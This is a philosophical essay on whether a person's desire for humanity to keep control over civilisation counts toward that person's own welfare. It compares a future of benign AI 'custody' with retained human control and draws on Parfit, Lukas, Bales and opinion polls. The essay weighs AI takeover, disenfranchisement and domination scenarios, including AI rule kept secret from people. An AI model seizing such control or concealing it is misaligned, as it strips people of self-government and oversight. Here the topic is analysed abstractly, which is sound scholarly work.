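# Whether desires about humanity's collective future count toward a person's own welfare

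## The question and the theories behind it

Desire-satisfaction theories of welfare hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants. They are among the leading philosophical accounts of welfare, and many economists adopted them in the twentieth century. They also face a well-known difficulty, because people want many things that lie far outside their own lives. For example, a person might want humanity to keep control of its own future. If AI systems took over that control and gave everyone a comfortable life, would that person be personally worse off? Different versions of the desire theory give different answers, even when their supporters agree on the facts.

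### Custody and retained control

The question is easiest to study by comparing two futures. Under *custody*, AI systems make the decisions that shape civilisation, such as what it builds, where it expands and which risks it runs. People have health, wealth, company and free choice in private matters, but no human process, such as a vote, court ruling, boycott or uprising, can change civilisation's course. Under *retained control*, people have the same benefits, but humans still make the decisions that shape civilisation.

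The comforts are equal by stipulation. Nobody goes hungry under custody, and nobody eats better under retained control. Any difference in a person's welfare must therefore come from the loss of collective control itself, or from what that loss does to other things the person cares about. The difference can be written as a quantity, the *loss from custody*:

loss from custody = welfare under retained control − welfare under custody

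A loss of zero means that custody costs this person nothing, whatever else may be wrong with it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe an outcome close to custody, in which humans stay wealthy but gradually lose their influence over the economy. They write that this would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if quality of life never fell below today's level. That judgement is about humanity as a whole, and it leaves open whether any particular person's life would be worse for that person.

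Welfare, also called well-being or "prudential value", is how good a life is for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the words "good for" to distinguish it from moral and aesthetic value. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. A gift to a development charity may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, but whether it is good for the donor is an open question. Similarly, Lukas (2010) points out in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* that a man who enslaved everyone on earth for his own benefit might have a very high level of welfare while being a disaster for the world.

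So a person can have excellent reasons to oppose custody, such as that it is unjust, undignified, or a waste of what humanity could have become, even if it is not bad for them. Darwall (2002) argues more generally in *Welfare and Rational Care* that if whatever a person valued were also what benefited them, self-sacrifice would be impossible except through weakness of will, since pursuing one's values could never leave one worse off on balance. For example, some of what Darwall tries to provide for his children will help them, if at all, only decades after his death, when little can still benefit him.

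### Three families of theory

Most philosophers sort theories of welfare into three families, following Parfit's appendix "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggests that the good things might include knowledge, rational activity and being a good parent, and the bad things might include deception and the loss of liberty or dignity.

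According to hedonists, people lose nothing from custody if the two futures contain the same pleasures and pains. Someone who grieved over the end of human control would be worse off, but only by the amount of the grief. An objective list theorist might include a share in collective self-government on the list, and would then conclude that custody harms everyone, even people who are glad to be rid of politics. For desire theorists, the answer depends on what each person wants, so two people with equally pleasant lives may fare differently under custody.

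Much of the appeal of desire theories over hedonism comes from cases in which a life feels good but seems to lack something. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience, such as that of writing a great novel, without the person knowing that it came from a machine. Many people would refuse to plug in. A desire theorist can explain the refusal, since someone who wants to write a novel would write nothing on the machine. Lukas makes the same point with a case from Thomas Nagel, in which a businessman is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all pretending. Hedonists have to say that his life is going very well for him, whereas a desire theory implies that it is going badly in two respects that matter a great deal to him, even though he will never find out.

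History also helps explain the appeal of desire theories. Pleasure is hard to measure and even harder to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which people's choices can reveal. Desire theorists can also argue against objective lists by appealing to a principle that Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, takes from Peter Railton: what is good for a person must have some connection with what that person would find attractive, at least if rational and aware. It is hard to believe that one could benefit people by giving them things that will never interest them at all.

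These arguments are not decisive. Hedonists can accept that people recoil from the experience machine but deny that the reaction shows what is good for them. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so caring about other things may be a useful habit without being an accurate guide to welfare. Critics who follow Aristotle object that desire theorists reverse the order of explanation. On their view, people want to write a great novel because they already think it worth doing, and the desire does not give the project its value.

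The businessman's case only partly helps with desires about who governs civilisation. His life is comfortable, but he lacks the love and respect he wants from others. The case supports the claim that facts a person never feels can affect that person's welfare. Because the love and respect he lacks would be directed at him, it does not support the much wider claim that any fact can affect a person's welfare if the person wants it to be true. A desire about who governs civilisation could count toward welfare only if the wider claim, or something between the two, were true.

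### The stranger with a fatal disease

Parfit tested the wider claim with an example. He imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. If all of a person's desires count toward welfare, this recovery makes Parfit's life go better. Parfit found that implausible and rejected the view that implies it, which he named the Unrestricted Theory. Philosophers often call the example "the stranger on the train", but Heathwood (2020) notes in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* that the train comes from an earlier passage in Parfit's book.

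The example works because, in standard versions of desire theory, a desire is satisfied whenever what the person wants is the case, even if the person doesn't feel satisfied or know about it. The same feature let desire theorists explain what was wrong with the businessman's life.

A desire about humanity can resemble Parfit's desire about the stranger. Someone might strongly want humans to go on making the decisions that shape civilisation, and AI systems might make them instead, without any change to this person's health, income, friendships or private choices. As in the stranger's case, the desire is sincere and strong, but it is about something out in the world that leaves the person's daily life unchanged. If the stranger's recovery did not affect Parfit's welfare, it is hard to see why AI systems making these decisions should affect this person's.

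The parallel is imperfect. The person belongs to humanity, whereas Parfit's only tie to the stranger is one meeting. People under custody may also know who is in charge, while Parfit never learns of the recovery. Philosophers disagree about how much this knowledge matters. In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett (2025) changes the example so that the desire lasts for many years and the person who has it hears of the recovery when it happens. He still finds no benefit to that person. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, finds it more plausible that Parfit gains something once he learns the news. If Barrett is right, the problem is what the desire is about, and telling people the truth about custody would not by itself make their desire count.

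The debate already includes desires about humanity's far future. Lukas lists some of his own desires, "borrowed from the literature", beginning with the wish that people in the 29th century flourish. Barrett mentions desires to live in a just world and for the war in Ukraine to end. Darwall discusses an interest in the planet's survival long after one's own death and, according to Metapsychology's review of his book, *Welfare and Rational Care*, concludes that its survival would add nothing to one's welfare. A wish for humans to keep control differs in content, since people might flourish in the 29th century without governing anything, but it raises the same doubt about whose welfare is at stake.

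### The scope problem

People want many things that seem to have no bearing on their own welfare. Barrett, borrowing Darwall's term, calls this the *scope problem*, while Lukas speaks of irrelevant desires and Heathwood of remote ones. James Griffin complained that "one's desires spread themselves so widely over the world" that their objects go far beyond anything that could plausibly affect one's own well-being. He also saw that this breadth is what makes the theory attractive. Counting every desire implies that the stranger's recovery was good for Parfit, but a theorist who excludes everything a person cannot feel can no longer explain what is wrong with the businessman's life.

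The scope problem is easy to confuse with a worry about worthless desires. John Rawls imagined a person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass, and many readers doubt that success would do the person any good, because they doubt that the aim is worth having. A stranger's recovery is plainly worth wanting, yet it still seems to do nothing for Parfit. Lukas's list does not separate the two problems, since it puts the flourishing of the 29th century next to the hope that Napoleon's favourite colour was blue. The distinction matters for custody because a thoughtful and well-informed person can want humans to keep control and can give good reasons for wanting it, so a desire theorist cannot exclude that desire on the ground that it is silly.

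One of the three responses Barrett sets out is to reject the desire theory. The question about custody must then be answered by hedonists, list theorists, or someone like Darwall, who holds that a person's welfare is whatever it makes sense to want for that person insofar as one cares about them.

Another option is to accept that every desire counts and that Parfit does gain from the stranger's recovery. Lukas defends this position, though Barrett reports that most philosophers find it too much to accept. On this view, custody frustrates a desire that counts, which is bad in itself for the person who has it.

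The remaining response keeps the theory but adopts a *scope rule*, which narrows the range of desires that count. Parfit preferred to count only desires about one's own life, and Barrett would count only what a person wants for his or her own sake. Drawing the line in the right place has proved hard. A rule strict enough to exclude the stranger may also exclude a devoted supporter's wish that the team should win, and Heathwood, in his guide to Parfit, thinks a victory is good for such a supporter. He wrote that, as of 2020, the problem still had no generally accepted solution. The supporter's case is as relevant to custody as the stranger's. Wanting humans to stay in charge is like wanting the stranger to recover, in that daily life goes on the same either way. But it can also be part of who a person is, as loyalty to a team is for some people, and then it is much less obvious that the person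 loses nothing if the desire is frustrated.

A verdict on custody therefore takes several decisions:

1. What the person wants. "Humans should keep control" can mean several things, and a person may want it for itself or only as a means to comfort and safety, which custody also provides.
2. Which desires count. The candidates are every desire, only the desires a person would have with full information, only desires about one's own life, and only aims or things wanted for one's own sake.
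3. What knowledge and timing require. A theorist has to say whether custody can harm people who never learn of it, and people who have died or stopped caring by the time it comes.
4. Whether custody damages the person's own projects. Someone whose life's work depends on humans staying in charge may lose by custody even if the desire about humanity does not count.
5. How to add up the results, first for one person, with strong desires weighing more than weak ones, and then for a population whose members want different things.

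## What exactly the person wants

In March 2026 a broad coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which contains the sentence "Humanity must remain in control." Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both endorsed it. Supporters who agree on little else may want different things from human control. The declaration lists national security, economic prosperity, civil liberties and self-government among the things at stake. AI custody of humanity would satisfy a ​supporter who wants prosperity, but not one who wants self-government. A desire theorist has to know what would satisfy a desire before asking whether it counts toward welfare.

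### Three ways of losing power

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three things that could happen to people if AI systems became powerful. *Incapacitation* is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, for example by finding food, shelter, friends and meaningful things to do. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. *Domination* is being subject to illegitimate power, where power over people is the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. Such power can be legitimate, as in an example Bales borrows of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses the authority to improve their skills and careers, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them.

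Custody disenfranchises humanity by definition, since it leaves no human process that can change civilisation's course. But Bales counts "the dictatorial whims of a single human" as human influence, so a human tyrant who shut everyone else out would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense. A person who wants democracy therefore wants more than for humanity to avoid disenfranchisement.

Bales also describes a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He regards humanity as largely disenfranchised in this future, because it has no say in what happens on the largest scale. This is milder than custody, since people on Earth still govern themselves. Someone who wants humans to run their own affairs could be content with it, but someone who wants humans to decide the fate of the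 galaxy could not, even though both might say that humanity should keep control.

Custody as defined does not incapacitate people, because it leaves their comforts and private choices intact. It would incapacitate them if the AI systems began to direct private life, for instance by deciding where people may live or what work they may do, or if the systems took so many resources that people could no longer live well. Some people may also be unable to build a meaningful life without taking part in public decisions. For them, custody would come close to incapacitation even if they kept every comfort.

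Whether custody is domination depends on what makes power legitimate, and Bales stays mostly neutral on that question. On one view he discusses, power over people is domination unless the powerful party uses it for those people's benefit. AI systems that ran the world for the sake of its human inhabitants would then not dominate them. On a laxer view, it is enough that people do in fact benefit, so even AI systems that cared nothing for humans might not dominate them, if their rule happened to be good for humans. Bales rejects the laxer view because he thinks such rule would still be domination, and that one should weigh this harm against the benefits.

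The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose argument Bales takes up, thinks that even a kind master dominates. His argument rests on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which holds that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their choices without having to answer to their interests, even if no one ever does. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house, but only for as long as the owner likes, and people living under friendly and overwhelmingly powerful AI systems would be in the same position. For republicans, power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest its use and, as a last resort, overthrow it.

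Custody rules out that kind of check. By Sparrow's argument, custody would therefore dominate people as long as the AI systems *could* take away their private freedoms, however unlikely that was. Only a limit on what the systems could do would prevent this. Bales mentions that a group of AI systems might set up institutions that restrict its own members' power over humans. If such institutions made it impossible for the systems to interfere in private life, custody would disenfranchise people without dominating them. A republican might reply that people would still depend on the AI systems to maintain the institutions.

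Sparrow's conclusion is about freedom, and unfree people do not automatically have lower welfare. According to a desire theory, domination is bad in itself for people only if they want not to be dominated. Many people do want this, but their desire is about their own relationship to the powerful. A person could easily have that desire without having one about who steers civilisation, or have the second without the first.

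### Control as a means and control for itself

People want control over AI partly because they fear that uncontrolled systems would harm or neglect them. Someone who wants control only for this reason wants it as a means to safety, as people want smoke alarms. Desire theorists usually count only *intrinsic desires* toward welfare, which are desires for something for its own sake. Otherwise, a man who wanted a smoke alarm only to protect his house would be worse off without one even if the house never caught fire.

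A thought experiment helps to tell the two kinds of desire apart. Suppose AI rule were certain to be permanently safe and generous to everyone, and the person fully believed this. If the person would no longer want humans to make the decisions, the desire was for safety or prosperity. Custody provides both, so this person loses nothing when human control ends. If the person would still want humans to decide, at least part of the desire is for something other than safety or prosperity.

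That something else need not be control itself. A person might want humans to govern because governing makes people wiser, or because it would be humiliating to live as someone's ward. One can repeat the test for each reason, for example by asking whether the person would still want human control if people became just as wise without it. Any desire for human control that remains after all these tests is intrinsic. In many people the desire would probably weaken without vanishing, and only the part that remained would count. The test covers what people want now, not how better information might change their desires.

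In practice, it is hard to get people to accept the supposition. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people what they would prefer to rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Some 81 percent chose a combination of both, 14 percent a human alone and 3 percent AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the result as a sign of how little people trust AI. If he is right, many respondents never accepted that the tool was more accurate, and their answers do not show that they wanted a human involved for its own sake. They may also have expected the two together to do better than either alone.

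The word "control" is ambiguous. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) note that writers on the subject usually mean control of the AI systems, whereas people may care more about control over other things, such as the food supply or their friendships. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that humanity might keep this ability without directly controlling AI. If AI systems worked out what sort of civilisation people would like and then built it, this would still be custody, because people would get what they wanted without setting the goal themselves. Humans would remain in control if AI systems carried out the decisions of a human parliament and the parliament could redirect them, however much of the work the systems did.

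Some people would accept comfort without power. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future much like custody, in which humans live very well but permanently lose power to AI systems and receive only a tiny share of the universe's resources. The essay treats this as a real loss, because so small a share would limit how far individuals could develop and how long their civilisation could last. It also argues that people who would rush ahead anyway mostly put the health and lifespan of people alive today before humanity's long future. Some other writers on AI risk would accept a future in which humans might receive less than 1 percent of world income, as long as everyone had a high standard of living and was treated well.

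Someone who accepts custody in this spirit can still lose something by it. A patient who would trade self-government for a cure may still want self-government for its own sake, and just want the cure more. Custody and retained control are being compared as futures that offer the same cures, so the remaining difference for the patient is that custody frustrates the desire for self-government. Only someone with no attachment to human control at all could accept custody without having such a desire frustrated.

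Bales suggests a different reason for acceptance, which is that it might be just for AI systems to have most of the influence in a mixed society where they had moral status and greatly outnumbered humans. He adds that this would not make it desirable to create such a society. A person convinced by the argument might judge custody to be fair and still wish that humans were in charge. For a desire theorist, the person's welfare depends on whether that wish is satisfied, even if they judge custody to be fair.

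### Who is supposed to decide

Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to someone, so one person or group can have it when another has lost it. "Humans decide" is true if any human process steers civilisation, but "I am one of those who decide" is true only if the speaker has a part in that process. A human dictator could truthfully say both, while everyone else could say only that humans decide.

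There is also a desire that falls between these, which is to belong to a group that governs itself. A citizen whose vote has never changed a result may still care a great deal that the country is not a colony. What this citizen wants is more than rule by some human or other, since a colonial governor is human too, but it is less than personal influence. (Whether it is a desire about the citizen or about the country becomes important if only desires about one's own life count.)

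The loss from custody is the difference between two futures, so a desire adds to it only if retained control would satisfy that desire better than custody would. Someone who wants a personal say, but would have none even under retained control, loses nothing with respect to that desire. The table applies this test to the desires described so far.

| What the person wants | Under custody | Under retained control |
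|---|---|---|
| A safe and comfortable life | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| That humans shape civilisation | Frustrated | Satisfied |
| To belong to a people that governs itself | Frustrated | Satisfied if the people govern, and not only a ruler |
| To have a personal say | Frustrated | Satisfied if the person has a vote or other influence |
| Not to live under unchecked power | Frustrated if AI systems could interfere in private life | Satisfied if no human ruler has such power either |

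Many people seem to want a say of their own. The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about democracy in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. When asked how they would most like their community's decisions to be made, 49.7 percent wanted to decide for themselves with an AI system helping them to understand the issues. Only 8.4 percent chose a human deciding on their behalf, and 3.7 percent chose an AI system deciding on their behalf. Most respondents apparently objected to handing over the decision at all, and cared less about whether a human or a machine received it. Keeping control might still disappoint them. Even in the local setting that mattered most to them, 45.8 percent felt that their opinion counted "a little" or "not at all", and one person's opinion counts for far less in the affairs of a whole civilisation.

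### What surveys have measured

Large majorities of Americans say they want humans to control AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults called it "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Roughly as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters were asked in February to choose between opposing statements, and 77 percent preferred the one saying that AI must stay under human control, with people deciding what to delegate and able to stop the systems when needed. Another 11 percent preferred to give AI more independence for the sake of speed and scale. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which covers 1,007 likely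 voters in June, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82 percent that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control.

The Future of Life Institute had an interest in the result, since it was testing the principles of a declaration it had endorsed, and the AI Policy Institute recruited its respondents from opt-in web panels. Still, three pollsters asked different questions and got similar figures, so the broad finding is probably sound. But it is little evidence of intrinsic desires. An off switch is a safety device, so people may want one only to be safe. The Future of Life Institute also offered speed and scale as the alternative to human control, but the relevant alternative is a safe and generous AI government. Fear may explain much of the support. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026),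 published by the Quinnipiac University Poll in September, found that 73 percent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

Other surveys ask about decisions that affect particular individuals. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than 1 in 10 of the 5,154 US adults surveyed in summer 2026 would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as who gets a job, a loan or parole. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 percent wanted no AI involvement at all. Opposition may be growing, since *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey and finds that the share who would exclude AI entirely from a range of decisions rose from 18 to 26 percent. These answers have more to do with domination and incapacitation than with disenfranchisement,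 because a person can insist on a human parole board without having a view about who should direct civilisation.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes closer to the question. In autumn 2025, the firm asked 2,000 US adults to rate possible effects of superhuman AI as reasons for or against developing it. Of these, 65 percent considered the replacement of human decision-making a good reason against, 66 percent said the same of the potential extinction of humanity, and 66 percent considered the creation of abundance a good reason in favour. So most respondents objected to replacement even with extinction listed as a separate item. But they rated each item on its own, and the firm did not ask them to imagine AI systems replacing human decision-makers without any danger.

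Another of the firm's questions works a little like the means-or-end test. About 30 percent said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while about another third would allow it after confirmation that humans could control it and make it safe. The people who said "never" may object to superhuman AI even if it were safe, or they may just doubt that anyone could ever confirm that it was safe and controllable.

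The Collective Intelligence Project has come closest to running the test. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 percent of its respondents said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 percent said that it should never set a criminal sentence. In every demographic group, at least 45 percent agreed that humans should make the decisions because "we humans are the ones affected". That reason doesn't depend on accuracy, so it would still apply if AI systems governed well.

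This is some evidence, though not strong, that many people want human control for more than its results. The organisation recruited its respondents online, 67 percent of them were under 35, and it does not present them as representative of any country. People who answered "never" could also have had their own interests in mind, since an accurate AI system might still treat them ungenerously. And "should never" expresses a judgement about what is right. A person can think AI rule would be wrong without strongly desiring anything about it, just as people can disapprove of a foreign country's constitution without much caring whether it changes.

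A sizeable minority is more open to letting AI decide. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, 37 percent of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. In the same organization's *Democracy and AI*, 28 percent thought an AI system should set aside existing rules, or overrule those in authority, when it calculates that the outcome would be better. These people may value human control mainly as a means to good outcomes, though someone can believe that a machine would decide better and still prefer to make the decision themselves.

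None of these surveys shows how many people want human control intrinsically, or how strongly they want it compared with other things. Respondents who answered "extremely important" were rating a priority for the government, and they could give several priorities that rating without giving up anything. The pollsters also didn't ask for whose sake people want human control. A pollster could learn more by describing custody, with its comforts guaranteed, and asking whether people would still prefer human rule. The next questions would be what people would sacrifice for it, and whether they wanted it for themselves, for their descendants or for humanity as a whole. The pollster would also have to check that respondents believed the guarantee.

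### Four people

Because the surveys leave so much open, scope rules are easier to compare if we stipulate what imaginary people want. Four such people are enough to show the main differences between the rules.

Ana has spent decades drafting rules and building organisations to keep humans in charge of major decisions, and she will regard her career as a failure if AI systems end up making them.

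Ben wants human control as strongly as Ana does, but he has never acted on the desire, whether by campaigning, giving money or choosing a job. He wants it for the sake of people who will live after him, because he thinks they should run their own world and not merely have a pleasant place in it. Those future people are the *target* of his desire, meaning the people he wants it for, as distinct from the thing he wants.

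Chen's desire is about herself. She wants, for her own sake, to belong to a people that governs itself. She does not need to hold office or cast a deciding vote, but she would hate to be a member of a species that others look after.

Dina was born under custody and has no desire for human control. AI systems have always made the large decisions in her world, and she hardly thinks about the arrangement.

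Ana, Ben and Chen would all pass the means-or-end test, because they would still want humans to decide even if they were certain that AI rule would be safe and generous forever. In the basic version of the case, custody begins during their lifetimes, and all four people know who is in charge. If humans kept control, ordinary people would have a vote, which would satisfy Chen as well as Ana and Ben.

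Dina is a difficult case for desire theories. If she wants nothing that custody denies her, she seems to lose nothing by it. The same would be true of a whole population like her, even if their great-grandparents would have been appalled by them. A critic could reject desire theories for this reason, arguing that people may have lost something valuable precisely when they have stopped missing it. A defender could answer that the great-grandparents would be judging Dina's life by their own desires, when the question is how good her life is for her.

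## If every desire counts

Under the simplest scope rule, everything a person wants counts toward that person's welfare, whether it concerns lunch or the far future of the species. Custody then looks bad for Ana, Ben and Chen, because it denies each of them something they strongly want. Whether that conclusion holds depends on how well the rule's few defenders can answer the objections.

### Lukas's three theses

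Lukas reduces the unrestricted theory to three claims:

1. It is good in itself for a person when something he or she wants is the case, and bad in itself for the person when it is not.
2. The amount of good or bad equals the strength of the desire.
3. The value of a life for the person living it, or of any part of that life, is the sum of these amounts.

A person's welfare is therefore the total strength of their satisfied desires minus the total strength of their frustrated ones. Suppose Parfit's desire for the stranger to recover has a strength of 5. The stranger's recovery would add 5 to Parfit's welfare and the stranger's death would subtract 5, a difference of 10. The units are arbitrary, so the 5 is meaningful only relative to the strength of Parfit's other desires.

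According to Lukas, the good thing for Parfit is the combination of his wanting the stranger to recover and the stranger recovering. The theory does not imply that the recovery itself is good for him. Likewise, human control would not benefit Ben if he did not want it. A person can therefore become better off either through a change in the world to match their desires or through a change in their desires to match the world.

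The first thesis, read literally, also covers desires for things wanted only as a means to something else. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, leaves open whether desire theorists should exclude these desires, partly because they are hard to tell apart from intrinsic ones. Excluding them would make no difference to Ana, Ben and Chen, who want what they want for its own sake. It would matter only for people who want human control as a means to safety. If their desire for control counts, custody would be bad for them even though they are safe.

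### The objection from irrelevance

Lukas turns Parfit's example into a short argument:

1. If the unrestricted theory is true, it is good in itself for Parfit if his desire about the stranger comes true, and bad in itself for him if it does not.
2. It is neither good nor bad in itself for Parfit.
3. So the unrestricted theory is false.

He then adds details that make the stranger seem as irrelevant as possible. The desire is mild, and Parfit soon forgets it. Parfit never wants to help with the cure or hear about it, and it happens long after his death. The argument is valid, and the theory clearly has the implication the objector claims, so the objection depends on whether the recovery really fails to benefit Parfit. Many philosophers think it obviously does, but Lukas asks what could justify that claim.

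One possible justification is that the recovery has nothing to do with Parfit. It could have happened if he had never existed, and it has no effect on him. Lukas agrees, but replies that, on the theory, the value lies in the combination of the recovery and Parfit's wanting it, which does involve Parfit. This is correct, but any desire involves its owner in such a combination, including a desire about the number of atoms in the universe. Lukas has shown that Parfit could benefit from the recovery, but he still needs a reason to think that Parfit does.

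### Must a benefit change the person?

The other justification comes from the philosopher Shelly Kagan's 1992 essay "The Limits of Well-Being," which Lukas quotes. Kagan reasons that raising someone's welfare benefits that person intrinsically, so it must alter the person's intrinsic properties, meaning those the person has regardless of how things stand elsewhere. On his view, a person just is a body and a mind, so a change in welfare must involve a change in one or the other. The stranger's recovery doesn't change Parfit's body or mind.

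Lukas illustrates the point with two possible worlds that differ by a single atom outside his body, so that the number of atoms is prime in one world but not in the other. In both worlds he wants it to be prime. The unrestricted theory implies that he has a better life in the world with the prime number, although he is exactly the same in both. Kagan admitted he had no argument proving that a benefit must change the person, but still found the idea "overwhelmingly plausible". If it is true, custody can harm Ben only by affecting his body or mind, for example by making him grieve, so AI systems that took control without his noticing would not harm him.

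In reply, Lukas distinguishes a person from that person's life. A person is probably a physical object, whereas a life is an event. Welfare concerns how good the life is for the person, so a difference in welfare requires a difference in the life but not in the person. To show that a life can differ when the person does not, Lukas imagines an exact duplicate of you who is alone in an otherwise empty universe. The duplicate has all your intrinsic properties, but his life is very different from yours. He has no children, lives in no country and reads no books, even if he believes he is reading one.

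Lukas concludes that a person's life includes many of their relations to other things. He was in St. Louis when he wrote the paper, and a thorough biographer would mention that. He thinks such a biographer should also record what he believed and whether it was true, and what he wanted and whether it came about. His life therefore contains a satisfied desire in the world with the prime number of atoms and a frustrated one in the other world.

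Lukas concedes that he cannot say exactly which relations belong to a life, and his appeal to biography supports a narrower theory than his own. Ana's biographer would certainly report whether humans stayed in control, because her career was almost entirely about that question. No biographer of Lukas would check whether the number of atoms was prime. Ben's case falls in between, because a biographer might mention his hopes for humanity without reporting what happened two centuries later.

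A later article by Kagan, *Me and My Life*, also contains a possible rejoinder. Kagan argues that philosophers have confused a person's being well off with a life's going well. If these are different, Lukas might show that Ben's life goes worse under custody without showing that Ben himself is any worse off.

The case of the deceived businessman gives desire theorists a better reason to reject Kagan's claim. His body and mind could be exactly the same whether his family loved him or only pretended to, so Kagan's claim implies that real love would not have benefited him. Anyone who accepts this implication has much less reason to be a desire theorist.

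### Why small benefits might look like none

Lukas responds to the objection by accepting that the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit. He argues, in part, that narrower rules about which desires count either fail to exclude the odd desires or lose what made the theory attractive. He also tries to explain why the recovery seems not to benefit Parfit.

He suggests that a person has perhaps millions or billions of desires over a lifetime. Most of them, and most of the strongest, are about the person's own experiences and immediate surroundings, such as wanting an itch to stop or the room to be less stuffy. Fewer are about family, friends and work, and only a few are about strangers or distant stars. People also have more desires about the things that matter to them. The tennis player Roger Federer has far more desires about tennis than Lukas does, so tennis affects Federer's welfare much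 more than Lukas's.

Parfit's concern for the stranger is one minor desire among many. If his other desires have a combined strength of a million, a gain of 5 is so small that it is easy to mistake for no gain at all. Lukas thinks the gain must be more than zero because Parfit cares, at least a little, whether the stranger recovers.

This explanation works well for trivial desires. Hardly anyone cares much about Napoleon's favourite colour, so it is unsurprising that any benefit from satisfying a desire about it would go unnoticed. The explanation works less well for Parfit's original example, in which he *strongly* wants the stranger to recover. Lukas's more detailed version makes the desire mild, and a mild desire is much easier to explain away.

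Yu (2022) makes a similar point in *Hidden Desires* by imagining that Parfit likes to meet strangers and forms a strong desire about each one's life. He never sees any of them again, and all the desires come true. On Lukas's account, Parfit should gain a great deal, yet he still doesn't seem to gain much.

Custody raises the same difficulty. If desires seem irrelevant only because they are weak and isolated, a strong desire that is connected to many others should seem relevant. Ana's case fits this prediction. Her desire is strong, many of her other desires depend on it, and she naturally seems to lose something. But Ben's desire is as strong as hers, and many people would still doubt that he is personally worse off when AI systems take over. Something else must explain their doubt, such as his wanting human control for the sake of other people.

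### Yu's hidden desires

Yu agrees with Lukas that the recovery benefits Parfit, but explains differently why it seems not to. People who want something usually also want to know whether it has happened. Someone who wants her mother to be happy will also want to know whether she is. Parfit doesn't mention such a desire in his example, but readers assume he has it. Because he never hears of the recovery, that desire is frustrated.

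Yu gives the desire for the cure a strength of 5 and the desire to know a strength of 3. When the stranger recovers, Parfit gains 5 and loses 3, for a net gain of 2. Readers who overlook the desire to know mistake this small gain for none. The loss recurs with each stranger, so it also reduces Parfit's total gain when he meets many.

One objection is that Parfit lacks the knowledge from the day he starts to want it, so the loss of 3 might come long before the gain of 5, and then the loss could not hide the gain. Yu answers that Parfit wants to know the outcome only once there is an outcome to know. Before that his desire is inactive, so the gain and the loss arrive at about the same time. Yu adds that even if this answer fails, Parfit gains only 5, while a person who gets what he wants and knows it normally gains 8, and this shortfall could mislead readers.

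Yu has a harder time explaining why Barrett finds no benefit even when Parfit hears of the recovery. Parfit's desire to know is then satisfied, so he should gain the full 8, and the benefit should be obvious. Those who share Barrett's reaction need a different explanation.

Yu also admits that a person's desire for future people to flourish may be much stronger than the desire to know whether they will. In that case most of the benefit remains, and Yu does not claim to have solved the problem completely. Ben seems to be such a person. If his desire for human control had a strength of 50 and his hidden desire to know had a strength of 3, the hidden desire would barely change the result.

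The hidden desire does not make custody less harmful. Yu explains why a benefit might look smaller than expected, but custody frustrates the main desire. The table applies Yu's numbers to someone who wants humans in control and also wants to know who is in charge.

| Future | Desire for human control | Desire to know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained control, and the person knows it | +5 | +3 | +8 |
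| Custody, and the person knows it | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| Custody in secret | −5 | −3 | −8 |

When the person knows about custody, the loss is 10, the same as it would be without the desire to know. When the AI systems keep their rule secret, the loss rises to 16. The theory therefore implies that deceiving people about custody makes custody worse for them, even if they feel better.

### Can anyone make a sacrifice?

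Another objection is that desire theories leave no room for self-sacrifice. Darwall makes a version of it, but the best-known version is in Overvold's *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (1980). Overvold argues against the view that a person's self-interest lies in whatever they most want to do, all things considered and with full information. This view counts altruistic desires as well as selfish ones, and Overvold uses "want" to cover any motive, including a sense of duty.

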